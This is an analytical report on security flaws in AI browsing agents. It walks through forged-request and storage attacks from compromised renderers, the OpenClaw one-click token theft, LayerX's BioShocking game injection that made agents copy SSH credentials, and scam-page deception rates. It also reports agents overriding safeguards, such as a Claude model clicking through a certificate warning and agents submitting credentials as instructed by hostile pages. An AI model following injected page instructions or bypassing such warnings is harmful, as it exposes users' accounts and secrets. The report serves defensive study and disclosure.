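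Commercial products vary more. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, a 2026 analysis by Yashar and Shelev for the security company Varonis, covers four of them. Perplexity's Comet has three built-in extensions that users cannot remove through the normal settings page. One of them has Chrome's "debugger" permission, which lets it click, scroll and type in any tab, and Perplexity's servers send it instructions such as where to click. OpenAI's Atlas instead lets pages from approved OpenAI domains use Mojo, Chromium's internal message system. The AI sidebars in Microsoft Edge and Brave could not yet carry out long tasks on their own.

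An agent also needs the user's sessions. As *AgentTell* (2026) describes, it signs in as the user where necessary and keeps the same browser profile throughout. What it learns on one site can then influence its actions on another, and the second site may be able to infer private information from those actions without attacking anything.

### Two attacks from a compromised renderer

Lee and colleagues assume that an attacker runs a website, gets an agent to visit it, and exploits a memory error to run native code in the renderer. The attacker must therefore control the renderer but does not need to escape the browser sandbox.

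In the first attack, which the researchers call malicious prompt injection, the attacker forges a request from the user to the agent. Normally, the task panel sends the user's request to the background script as a message. The background scripts in the vulnerable products accepted any message in the right format without checking which part of the extension had sent it. Ordinary page scripts cannot send such messages because Chrome hides the necessary functions from them, but native code in the renderer can send them through the lower-level software that the content script relies on.

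Forging a user request is more reliable than ordinary prompt injection because the text arrives as the user's own request rather than as part of a web page. When Lee and colleagues put instructions in web pages, the attacks failed on tasks that needed several actions, but their forged requests worked on such tasks.

The second attack reads the extension's storage. The browser process checks that the renderer asking for data has loaded the extension's content script. If the extension is active on the attacker's page, that page's renderer has loaded the script, so the request passes the check.

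The researchers tested both attacks on Chromium 130, using two known flaws. In one demonstration, the user was signed in to a test copy of HotCRP, a website for submitting research papers. The attacker's page made BrowserOS open the site, download the user's unpublished paper, summarize its abstract, and visit an address that contained the summary. In another, the attacker read the user's chat history from Nanobrowser and had the agent write and send a convincing phishing email from the user's Gmail account.

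| Product and version | What a forged request could do | What the attacker could read from storage |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS 0.28.1 | Read other sites, open pages, click, type, use the chat history | API key |
| Vibe 0.1.8 | Read other sites, use the chat history | API key |
| Nanobrowser 0.1.12 | Read other sites, open pages, click, type, use the chat history | API key, chat history |
| Eko 3.1.1 | Read other sites, open pages, click, type | API key, chat history |
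| Magical 3.117.1 | Read other sites, open pages | Name, email address |
| Bardeen 3.36.0 | Read other sites, open pages | Name, email address |
| HARPA AI 11.4.0 | Read other sites, use the chat history | API key, chat history |
| Sider 5.21.1 | Read other sites | API key, email address, chat history |
| WebPilot 0.10.0730 | None of these | API key, chat history |

Sider had six million users in the Chrome Web Store, far more than any other extension in the study. WebPilot resisted the first attack only because it could do little besides summarize pages.

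The agent probably does not have to be the one that opens the attacker's page. These extensions also put their content scripts into pages a person visits, so clicking a link with the extension enabled would carry the same risk.

BlueMoon's two V8 flaws would have given an attacker the control these attacks require. If the victim had one of these extensions installed, the attacker might have been able to read their email, even on the newer releases of Windows 11 where the kit could not escape the sandbox.

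The conference reviewers accepted the study but noted that the attacker needs a memory-corruption flaw in the browser, which they took to mean a zero-day, and that earlier researchers had already forged messages from a compromised renderer to steal an extension's stored data. Against an outdated browser, however, an attacker can use a publicly reported flaw instead of a zero-day. Lee and colleagues count at least one such Chrome flaw every two months, on average, that allowed code to run in a renderer. The point about earlier research is fair, although traditional extensions rarely let attackers act on any website they choose.

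### Where site isolation still holds

The study's title overstates its findings. A compromised renderer still could not read another site's pages directly, because the browser process would block the request. The attacker had to get the agent to read them, which it had permission to do. Security researchers call this kind of program a "confused deputy", meaning one that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate powers.

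The browser process also tracks which website each renderer is displaying. It attaches this information, called the origin, to every message it delivers, and an attacker who controls a renderer cannot change it. The extensions received the correct origin with each forged request but did not check it.

Storage can have similar protection. HARPA AI kept its secrets in storage that Chrome reserves for the extension's own origin, so a compromised renderer could not read them directly. But the extension's background script sent those secrets to any content script that requested them, so the attack still worked.

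Neither attack by itself gives access to the computer's files or installs malware. Lee and colleagues did not test Comet or Atlas, whose closed code is harder to examine. According to Yashar and Shelev, when a web page sends a command to Comet's extension, the browser process checks the page's origin against a list of approved domains. An attacker's own page would fail that check, even if the attacker fully controlled its renderer.

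An attacker could instead look for a flaw in an approved website. Cross-site scripting, a common web flaw, lets an attacker run a script on someone else's site. It normally exposes only that site, but on an approved domain it could give the attacker control of the agent. Yashar and Shelev simulated this for Edge by impersonating Microsoft's Copilot site. They called a tool that reads the page the user is viewing, and copied content from a private GitHub repository. They didn't need a renderer exploit, but a real attacker would have to find a flaw in Microsoft's site or impersonate it. Brave avoids this risk by loading its assistant's interface from the browser's own files.

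### The fixes, and a redesign that removed a barrier

Most of the fixes Lee and colleagues propose are small. The background script should accept requests only if their origin and address match those of the task panel. Extensions should block content scripts from accessing extension storage and pass them only harmless settings, such as the color theme. They should also avoid sending secrets to the renderer. Sider, for example, let content scripts read the API key to check whether a model was available, although its background script could have made that check.

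These changes do not stop ordinary prompt injection, so the researchers also prevented the agent's planning step from reading web pages and had a second model compare each proposed action with the user's request and the plan. They tested this defense on 100 web tasks.

| | BrowserOS, before | BrowserOS, after | Nanobrowser, before | Nanobrowser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection attacks that succeeded | 89% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
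| User tasks completed | 20% | 14% | 27% | 29% |

The injected text contained only an instruction to open a web address, and the researchers did not write attacks specifically to fool the second model. BrowserOS completed almost a third fewer tasks than before, though the researchers call this loss modest.

The researchers reported the flaws to every vendor. When they wrote the paper, only BrowserOS had addressed them, and it had also redesigned its agent. In the new design, the task panel sent requests to a server program on the user's computer. But that server also accepted requests from web pages, so an attacker who persuaded a user to open a page could give the agent commands without exploiting a memory error.

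### Trail of Bits and the missing boundaries

Other researchers took control of agents without compromising a renderer. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a threat model with four "trust zones": the agent's conversation with the user, the outside servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and the company identifies four kinds of movement that can cause harm.

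| Name | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the conversation | The agent reads a page that contains hidden instructions |
| CTX_IN | From the user's websites into the conversation | The agent reads the user's email |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the conversation into the user's websites | The agent signs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT | From the conversation to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

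An attacker can combine INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. In one test, a document told the agent to find a name on a website where the user was signed in, then open a web address containing that name. The attack worked because the agent's requests automatically carried the user's cookies, so the website treated those requests as the user's own.

The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because it limits what scripts on one site can do to another, and the agent is not a script on either site. The model may also be unable to tell the sites' content apart. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that in the text or image the model receives, another company's advertisement appears next to the site's own checkout button with no boundary between them.

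Trail of Bits proposes a similar policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins of everything the agent has read in a conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one site, the agent may contact only that site, and if it contains more than one, the agent may send no requests at all. This would stop the theft of the name in the test. It would also stop the agent from summarizing a news article and sending the summary through Gmail, a task that Lee and colleagues use to show what BrowserOS is for.

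Trail of Bits does not name the browsers it tested because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Users therefore cannot tell whether their browser was tested or has since improved.

### Passwords in Browser Use

Because Browser Use is open source, outsiders can see how it handles passwords. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) examined its code and found two serious weaknesses.

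The first flaw was in how the agent checked its list of allowed websites. If a user supplied a list, the agent was supposed to open only the sites on it. Version 0.1.44 treated the text before the first colon in a web address's host section as the website's name, but an address can include a username and password before the real name. An attacker could put an allowed website's name in the username position, and the agent would approve an address that led somewhere else, such as a private service on the user's own computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-47241, disabled the software's only built-in protection of this kind. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

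The other weakness involved stored passwords, which Browser Use kept from the model by giving it placeholders and inserting the real values only when the agent acted. This protects a password from the company that runs the model, but not from an attacker who can control the agent's actions. In the researchers' demonstration, a GitHub page contained instructions for the agent to visit another website and submit every placeholder it had. Browser Use would then replace the placeholders with the real username and password.

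The prompt also contained no warning about hostile content, and the software put web page text near the end, where models tend to give it more weight. The researchers describe a working attack but do not report how often it succeeded.

### From the agent to the operating system

Some agents can also reach the user's files or start programs. *Mind the Web* (2025) reports that an agent running on the user's computer often has the same file access as the user's other programs. Yashar and Shelev found that Comet's page-reading tool could open a file on the computer when they asked for it in the chat.

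In November 2025, the security company SquareX described a more serious route in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*. The company said that Comet's agent extension could start programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. In its demonstration, a fake copy of another Comet extension put a script into a Perplexity page. The script sent the agent extension a command to run ransomware, malware that locks the victim's files.

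Perplexity called the claims "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Perplexity said the demonstration required developer mode and a person to install the fake extension, and that users have to approve local commands. SquareX said it had not needed that approval, and that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after the demonstration. Perplexity told SecurityWeek it knew of no attacks on its users.

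The demonstration does not show that a web page could have done this alone, because someone who can persuade a user to install a malicious extension in developer mode already has considerable access. SquareX replied that it wanted to show how much the interface allowed, and that attackers could reach it in other ways. If an attacker had found a flaw in an approved Perplexity page, they might have been able to use the interface in place of a sandbox escape in an exploit chain.

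### Old versions of Chromium

Trail of Bits says many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security fixes, but it gives no figures for individual products.

Ukani and colleagues recorded the browser version of each of their eight agents and considered only one browser significantly out of date. It belonged to Director, an agent that runs on the servers of a company called Browserbase. On 19 September 2025, Director used Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions behind and had 340 flaws listed in a public database. The researchers reported the problem on 26 October, and Browserbase dismissed the report the next day, but Director had a current version by 13 November.

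AI code editors have taken longer than mainstream browsers to get Chromium security fixes. Cursor and Windsurf are based on Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, which is built on Electron, a framework that includes a copy of Chromium. When Microsoft updates VS Code, the makers of Cursor and Windsurf have to add the changes to their own versions. OX Security's *The curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* found both editors six major Chromium versions behind while VS Code was up to date. It lists several known flaws in them, including CVE-2025-4609, a flaw in Chrome on Windows that Google investigated after the one used in Operation ForumTroll.

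In October 2025, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* reported that the two editors had not updated Chromium since 21 March and that researchers had published at least 94 flaws in that time. By comparison, Chrome's users waited 27 days for the fix to BlueMoon's first flaw. OX Security estimated that the editors had 1.8 million users.

OX Security tested one of the flaws, CVE-2025-7656, an error in one of V8's compilers. A link opened Cursor and prompted its agent to visit a web page in the built-in browser, and the page crashed the editor. The same page had no effect on the current version of VS Code. OX Security says attackers could develop the flaw into a way to run code, but it demonstrated only the crash. The count of the other 93 flaws is based on the version number and may include some that attackers could not use in an editor.

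OX Security contacted Cursor and Windsurf on 12 October. Windsurf had not replied when OX Security published its findings. Cursor replied that a crash users cause themselves was outside its security program. After complaints in a forum thread, Cursor's security team said it expected to fix the known flaws by the end of October. The team also argued that the risk was limited because a user had to open the link and, by default, approve the agent's use of the browser.

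Cursor 1.7.53, released on 20 October, still contained Chromium 132. Cursor 2.0 followed on 29 October with release notes that did not mention Chromium, while Windsurf's notes for that month listed a newer version, according to KomodoSec (2025). A user in the forum thread later found Chromium 138 in Cursor, which fixed the flaw OX Security had tested but was already at least two major versions old.

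Cursor's argument about approval is reasonable for a person who reads each request. The approval step offers less protection to someone who has told the agent to proceed without asking, or who approves requests out of habit. And a person who sees only a normal-looking web address cannot tell whether the page will exploit the browser.

### Warnings that agents do not show

An up-to-date browser can lack some of Chrome's usual protections. Ukani and colleagues asked the eight agents to open a harmless test page that Google Safe Browsing lists as dangerous. Only Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use showed a warning, which came from the browsers they worked in. The researchers told the makers of the other six, whose responses varied widely.

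| Agent | Response by early December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity fixed the problem |
| Amazon Nova Act | Amazon paid a reward and was still investigating |
| Project Mariner | Google gave it the second-highest priority and was investigating |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI dismissed the report |
| Director | Browserbase dismissed the report |
| Browser Use | No response |

Because Safe Browsing misses many new sites, these warnings matter more for older exploit pages and ordinary phishing.

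The agents also handled websites' certificates differently. Director opened sites with expired and untrusted certificates without a warning. Browser Use showed a warning for an untrusted certificate, but the Claude model controlling it clicked through to finish its task. On an untrusted network, either failure could let an attacker inject content even into HTTPS websites.

Amazon Nova Act and Browser Use also turned off the encryption of saved passwords on Linux, which would help an attacker who reached the browser's files. Browser Use reversed this before the researchers reported it, and Amazon added a warning to its documentation. All eight agents passed the tests for blocking insecure connections and insecure content within secure pages.

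The study reports 30 "vulnerabilities", but seven of them consist only of an agent sending data to a remote model. Others concern cookie banners and tracking, which affect privacy but do not help an attacker take over the browser.

### Agents without a browser sandbox

Ukani and colleagues made 15 measurements but did not check whether the browser sandbox was on. For agents that run on servers, the sandbox may matter more than the browser's version number. Companies often run these agents' browsers in containers, which isolate programs from each other but share one operating system kernel. Mudryi and colleagues list loosened sandbox rules as a high risk and say operators often loosen them to let the browser use a graphics processor. They do not measure how many agents run this way.

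If the browser sandbox is off, an attacker who controls the renderer immediately has the same access as the account that runs the browser. Someone who adapted BlueMoon's two V8 exploits to Linux would then not have needed a sandbox escape, and only the container would have separated the attacker from the rest of the server. Mudryi and colleagues warn that the container itself often holds passwords and API keys for the agent's tasks in ordinary files.

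## One-click attacks on agents that need no browser exploit

An attacker can sometimes take over an agent, and even the computer it runs on, without exploiting a memory error in the browser. In early 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, let attackers do this through the browser's normal functions. That June, the security company LayerX described a web page that used only text to make six AI browsing products copy login credentials.

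### How a link exposed OpenClaw's token

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that usually runs on the user's own computer. People give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can read their messages and run commands. It came out in November 2025 and had more than 149,000 GitHub stars by early February, according to The Hacker News (2026).

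A background program called the gateway controls the agent, and the user manages the gateway through a control page in an ordinary browser. After the user signs in, the browser stores a token, a secret code that proves to the gateway that commands come from the user.

Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, worked out how to steal this token and use it to run commands on the victim's computer (remote code execution, or RCE). depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the theft to three steps in the control page's code. The page accepted and saved a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address immediately, and sent the token as part of the connection. Each step was safe by itself, but together they let an attacker write a link that gave the attacker's own server as the gateway, so the victim's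 browser sent the token there. The victim did not have to click that particular link, because a malicious page could open it in a background window.

If the victim's gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could now log in to it. But most users had set up OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own computer. Levin got around this by having the malicious page's script make the connection, since the script ran in a browser on that computer.

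The same-origin policy would normally hinder this attack, but it does not restrict WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that a page and a server can exchange messages. A WebSocket server has to check which website is connecting, and OpenClaw's gateway did not. The extensions that Lee and colleagues attacked similarly ignored the origin they received with each message.

Chrome did not yet ask users before letting a website contact programs on their computer. Branquinho (2026) thought this might change soon, in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*.

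OpenClaw had two protections that might have limited the damage. By default, it asked the user before running a dangerous command, and users could make it run commands inside a container. But anyone with the token could change both settings through the gateway. Levin's exploit turned off the confirmation, moved commands out of the container and then ran a command directly on the computer. This took milliseconds, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything.

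Levin told The Hacker News that these protections were meant to contain harmful actions by the AI model, for instance after a prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to stop this attack too. The model made no decisions in Levin's exploit because the commands went straight to the gateway, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it.

The attack depended on which browser opened the page. An agent working in the user's everyday browser would have exposed the token just as the user would, but an agent using a separate browser that had never signed in to the control page would have had no token to leak.

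MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of 8.8 and lists user interaction as "required". BlueMoon's first Chrome flaw has the same score, although attackers needed two more flaws to run commands on the computer.

### The fix, and the evidence of real attacks

Ethiack, another security company, found the flaw independently by running its AI testing tool on its own OpenClaw installation. Branquinho, an engineer there, writes that the tool found and confirmed the token theft in about 1 hour and 40 minutes on 26 January. Ethiack told OpenClaw's developers the same day, and they added a fix to the main code on 28 January.

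Ethiack's full exploit differed from Levin's in its last step, which used the stolen token to message the agent and ask it to run the attacker's commands. The model could therefore in principle have refused.

The fix was released in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), users must now confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it. depthfirst advised users to replace any token that might have leaked, since an attacker might still be able to use it after the update.

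The confirmation means opening a link is no longer enough for the attack to succeed, but it works only if someone notices that the address is wrong. An agent operating the browser might approve it, as the Claude model controlling Browser Use clicked through a certificate warning to finish its task. Researchers at Oasis Security later reported a related flaw, ClawJacked, which OpenClaw's developers fixed on 26 February, according to Admin By Request.

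Evidence that criminals used the malicious link is weak. On 3 February, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded only a proof of concept. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogs attack techniques, investigated several OpenClaw attacks that month and rated the use of malicious links as "demonstrated" rather than "realized", its term for techniques already seen in real attacks.

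On 19 February, *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) gave a contrary account, listing the flaw among those that criminals were exploiting. But in ClawHavoc, the campaign it connects with the flaw, the operators offered malware disguised as cryptocurrency tools and other add-ons. This was not a one-click attack, because victims had to install an add-on and follow setup instructions that told them to run a command.

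The security company VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on the same day, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). The timing suggests that VulnCheck may have relied on Cheek's report, so its listing may not be independent evidence. The US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities still did not include the flaw in spring 2026, as Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows.

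Attackers had the means, since Exploit Intel lists four working exploits that anyone could download. They may have preferred easier methods. MITRE reports that in January a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and got credentials for connected apps from the agents' configuration files. An attacker could have done the same without sending anyone a link.

### BioShocking, a game that ends in theft

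In the OpenClaw attack, a flaw in ordinary software exposed the agent's controls. BioShocking instead manipulates the AI model. LayerX named it after BioShock, a video game whose main character has been brainwashed to obey a certain phrase.

LayerX built a web page containing a puzzle game and asked each agent to win it. The game rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned this, the page told it to go to another address on the same site and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected the browser to a GitHub repository belonging to the user's employer, which the agent could open because the user was signed in. The agent copied SSH credentials, which are used to log in to other computers, submitted them to the game as its answer, and reported that it had won.

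The attack worked on all five browsers and the one extension that LayerX tested. LayerX reported the problem to the vendors months before publishing, with mixed results.

| Product | Date of LayerX's report | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Perplexity closed the report or ignored it |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | OpenAI fixed the problem |
| Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
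| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic's patch failed |

The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX used for the test, so no real secrets leaked. The user had asked the agent to play the game, so following the page's instructions was part of the task. That makes the attack easier than one in which an agent comes across hostile text while doing something else. LayerX does not report how many times it ran the test on each product, so its success on all six shows that the attack can work on each of them, but not how reliably.

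LayerX thinks the agents came to believe they were in a game and stopped applying their usual safety rules. This is plausible, but the published test doesn't include a version of the page without the wrong answers. The agents might have copied the credentials anyway, because the user had asked them to win and the page presented copying the text as the last step. The redirect may also have helped the attack, since the instruction did not mention GitHub or a password.

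The rule Trail of Bits proposed for agents would have blocked the theft under either explanation. It would have let the agent contact only the puzzle's site after reading the puzzle, so the agent could not have followed the redirect to GitHub.

According to The Hacker News (2026), LayerX had previously shown that a single click could hijack Comet and steal data. BioShocking is easy to copy. It requires only one web page and no conventional software flaw, according to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*.

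### Would attackers bother with a browser exploit?

If a puzzle can make an agent hand over credentials, attackers may seem to have little reason to use a browser exploit against it. An exploit chain for the latest Chrome takes skill to build, while a page of text costs almost nothing, can work on any operating system, and keeps working after a browser update. Text is the obvious first choice for stealing something the agent can already read.

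But the success of a text-based attack depends on the model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reports. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

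Anthropic later reported much better results for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model's browser agent had a 3.7% success rate without additional safeguards and zero with them, across 129 test scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and another blocks dangerous actions. The two models' results are not directly comparable because the tests differed.

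Zero successes in 129 scenarios also does not prove that the agent is immune. If the scenarios were independent and representative of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That rate might be enough for an attacker whose page reached thousands of agents, but probably not for a spy with one chance to attack one official, who might pay for a more reliable method.

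Real attackers had made little sophisticated use of prompt injection on the public web by early 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages each month, for known kinds of injection and found mostly experiments and pranks (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*). Some pages told AI assistants to delete the files on the user's machine, but Google thought such simple instructions were unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

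The security company Forcepoint did not find sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either, although it saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organized tools (Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). These findings provide little evidence about targeted attacks. Common Crawl omits most social media and pages that require a login, and it would probably miss a website that attackers set up for a single day, as some of BlueMoon's users did.

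### What running code adds

Levin's OpenClaw exploit showed that attackers who can run their own code do not have to persuade the model. Anthropic's two safeguards would not help against such an attack, or against an exploit that escapes the browser sandbox, because they check only what the model reads and what it tries to do.

Code can also reach things that the agent cannot. An agent that only summarizes web pages may have no tool for opening files, so even a perfect prompt injection could not make it read the user's documents. An attacker with a full exploit chain could read those documents and install malware such as GemStone. This advantage is smaller against an agent like OpenClaw, whose users have already allowed it to run commands, because a successful prompt injection may lead to code execution by itself.

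Injected text can also persist, which weakens persistence as a reason to prefer an exploit. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page tricked OpenClaw's model into running a script. The script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it new commands from a remote server. MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored text from websites in its memory the same way as the user's commands, with no expiry date. Still, instructions in an agent's memory have an effect only while the agent is running and the model follows them, whereas malware installed on the computer can keep running after the user has deleted the agent.

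The cost of an exploit also deters attackers less than it used to. Kits such as BlueMoon and DarkSword pass from group to group, and an attacker who already has one can reuse it at little cost while it still works. The OpenClaw flaw, which gave complete control of a computer without a browser exploit, was even less expensive to find. An AI tool found it in under two hours. That is weak evidence of what it would cost to break Chrome, whose developers have spent years adding defenses, but new agent software may contain many simpler mistakes.

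A watering hole built for human visitors will also exploit an agent's browser, even if the attacker never targeted agents, as long as the browser is vulnerable and passes any visitor check. The attacker has already paid for the exploit and loses nothing when an agent opens the page.

An attacker could also combine the two methods, using text on a trusted site to send the agent to a page with an exploit. The model would then only have to open a link, which looks much less suspicious than copying a password. Lee and colleagues injected instructions that only told the agent to open a link, and these often worked before the researchers added their defenses.

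## How often people and AI agents click on hostile links

An exploit page can attack only the browsers that open it, so the danger from one-click attacks depends partly on how often people and AI agents follow hostile links. Organizations have for years sent their employees fake phishing emails to measure how often they click. Tests of agents are newer, and most start with the agent already on a hostile page and measure what it does there.

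### Phishing tests at a large hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analyzes one of the largest phishing experiments on people. Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Each employee received one email a month for eight months, from a set of ten. Employees failed if they clicked the link, whether or not they then typed in a password, so the results are especially relevant to browser exploits that need only a click.

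The share of recipients who clicked depended heavily on the message. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Subject of the email | Recipients | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Enrollment in benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
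| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

About 12.7% of the emails across all ten messages led to a click. Fewer than one recipient in fifty clicked the link in warnings about a password or an account, the most familiar kind of phishing, while more than one in four clicked the link in news about vacation and the dress code. These rates include recipients who never opened the email, so the rate among those who read it was presumably higher.

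In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. That figure would have been about 66% if every employee had had the same 12.7% chance of clicking on each of eight emails. It was lower mainly because some people were consistently careful while others clicked repeatedly. About 3.5% clicked at least four times, and one person clicked on every email they received.

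The hospital had set its email filters to let the test messages through, so the results apply only to hostile mail that reaches an inbox. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the organization receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if blocking works 99.9% of the time, roughly 15,000 malicious emails could get through each month. That is less than one per employee, slightly fewer than the experiment sent.

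Some of the clicks came from Microsoft's email service, which opened the links to check them. The hospital had not fully blocked this in two of the early months, so Ho and colleagues removed every click from a Microsoft address. In a real campaign, such visits would have taken an automated browser to the attack page, and ForumTroll's visitor check was probably meant to detect them.

### What training changed

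The hospital randomly divided its employees into five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training material whenever they clicked on a test link, and the control group saw an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, while the failure rates for the most and least convincing emails differed by 29 points. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the hospital's mandatory annual security course.

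The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw the training, and only a minority clicked each month. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who finished the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful than those who didn't finish.

Earlier research had mostly found that training helped, but many of those studies took place in laboratories or had no control group. Without a control group, clicks might fall only because the later emails were easier to recognize. Ho and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Lain and colleagues that had a control group and followed 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a later, smaller study, the same team found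 that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning employees that failing future tests would have consequences. Most of the benefit may therefore come simply from reminding people of the threat.

### Agents on deceptive pages

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tricks that scammers use on people also work on agents. In this kind of attack, called AgentBait, a web page presents a harmful step as part of the task. For example, a customer survey might ask for a bank card number to enter the participant in a prize draw. Unlike BioShocking, AgentBait does not try to convince the model that normal rules no longer apply.

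The researchers generated 500 tasks in five everyday settings, including shopping, job applications and answering email. Each task combined one of five kinds of persuasion with one of four harmful requests. They tested five open-source agent frameworks, which connect an AI model to a browser. All five used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, ranging from 62.6% to 72.0% across the frameworks.

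The agents granted unnecessary permissions, such as access to a camera, in 80.9% of the tests that asked for them. They downloaded untrusted files in 69.9% and entered sensitive data, such as card numbers, in 56.4%. A downloaded file usually does nothing until a person or program opens it, so the download rate is not an infection rate.

Persuasion explains only part of these results. In a separate test, a course registration form ended with an inappropriate request. The agents complied 55% of the time even when the page gave no reason for the request, apparently because they tend to complete whatever form they are given. When the page described the request as part of registering for the course the user wanted, compliance rose to 78.4%.

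The researchers copied 26 real websites and added deceptive pop-ups to check that the attacks did not depend on simplified pages. The success rate fell by 12.4%, mainly because the agents got lost, clicked on the wrong element or crashed. Excluding those failures, the success rate was above 70%. Getting lost or crashing would not reliably protect an agent from a browser exploit, because the exploit may run before the agent tries to do anything.

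Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes the security company's 2025 tests of a commercial product, Perplexity's Comet. The testers created a fake Walmart store with a single request to an AI website builder and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet found the watch, filled in the user's saved address and card details, and placed the order without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio does not report how often each happened.

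Guardio also emailed a Comet user from a ProtonMail address, posing as a Wells Fargo investment manager. The email linked to a real phishing site that had been online for several days. Comet treated the message as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it and helped the user fill in the login form. If the site had contained a working browser exploit, Comet would have triggered it before the user saw the page.

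In a third test, the user asked Comet to deal with a message about blood test results. A link in the message led to a fake captcha, a check meant to distinguish people from bots. Hidden text told the agent that it could solve this one itself. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file.

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet proceeds on its own once a task starts, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. This may make Comet especially exposed to hostile links. The index found no published safety evaluations of Comet as an agent.

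*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, from May 2026, covers a broader range of tricks. It lists 20 attacks, some from the ordinary web and some specific to AI models. The researchers implemented 18 of them and, to test generality, reproduced 14 on four major models from several vendors. Ten older web threats worked again, often in a stronger form, once a page could influence the agent. The paper attributes this to agents being unable to tell the steps of a task from an attack. Reproducing an attack on several models shows that the weakness is common, but not how often an agent would fall for the attack in normal use.

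### Newer models on 363 scam sites

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones do better. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings and investment platforms. They asked agents to do ordinary tasks on these sites, such as buying a product, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment. In many real scams nothing looks wrong until after the victim has paid, so the researchers made sure a warning sign was visible before that step.

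Scam sites deceived OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 11% of the tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 18%, Kimi K3 in 23% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. Versions of Gemini and Qwen were in between. The study did not include the strongest models available at the time. The agents completed at least 94% of the same kinds of tasks on legitimate sites, so they were not avoiding scams by refusing everything.

The agents complied with 28% of the scams that asked for payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's instructions contained a password or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it. Fake security alerts and malicious downloads succeeded about 8% of the time.

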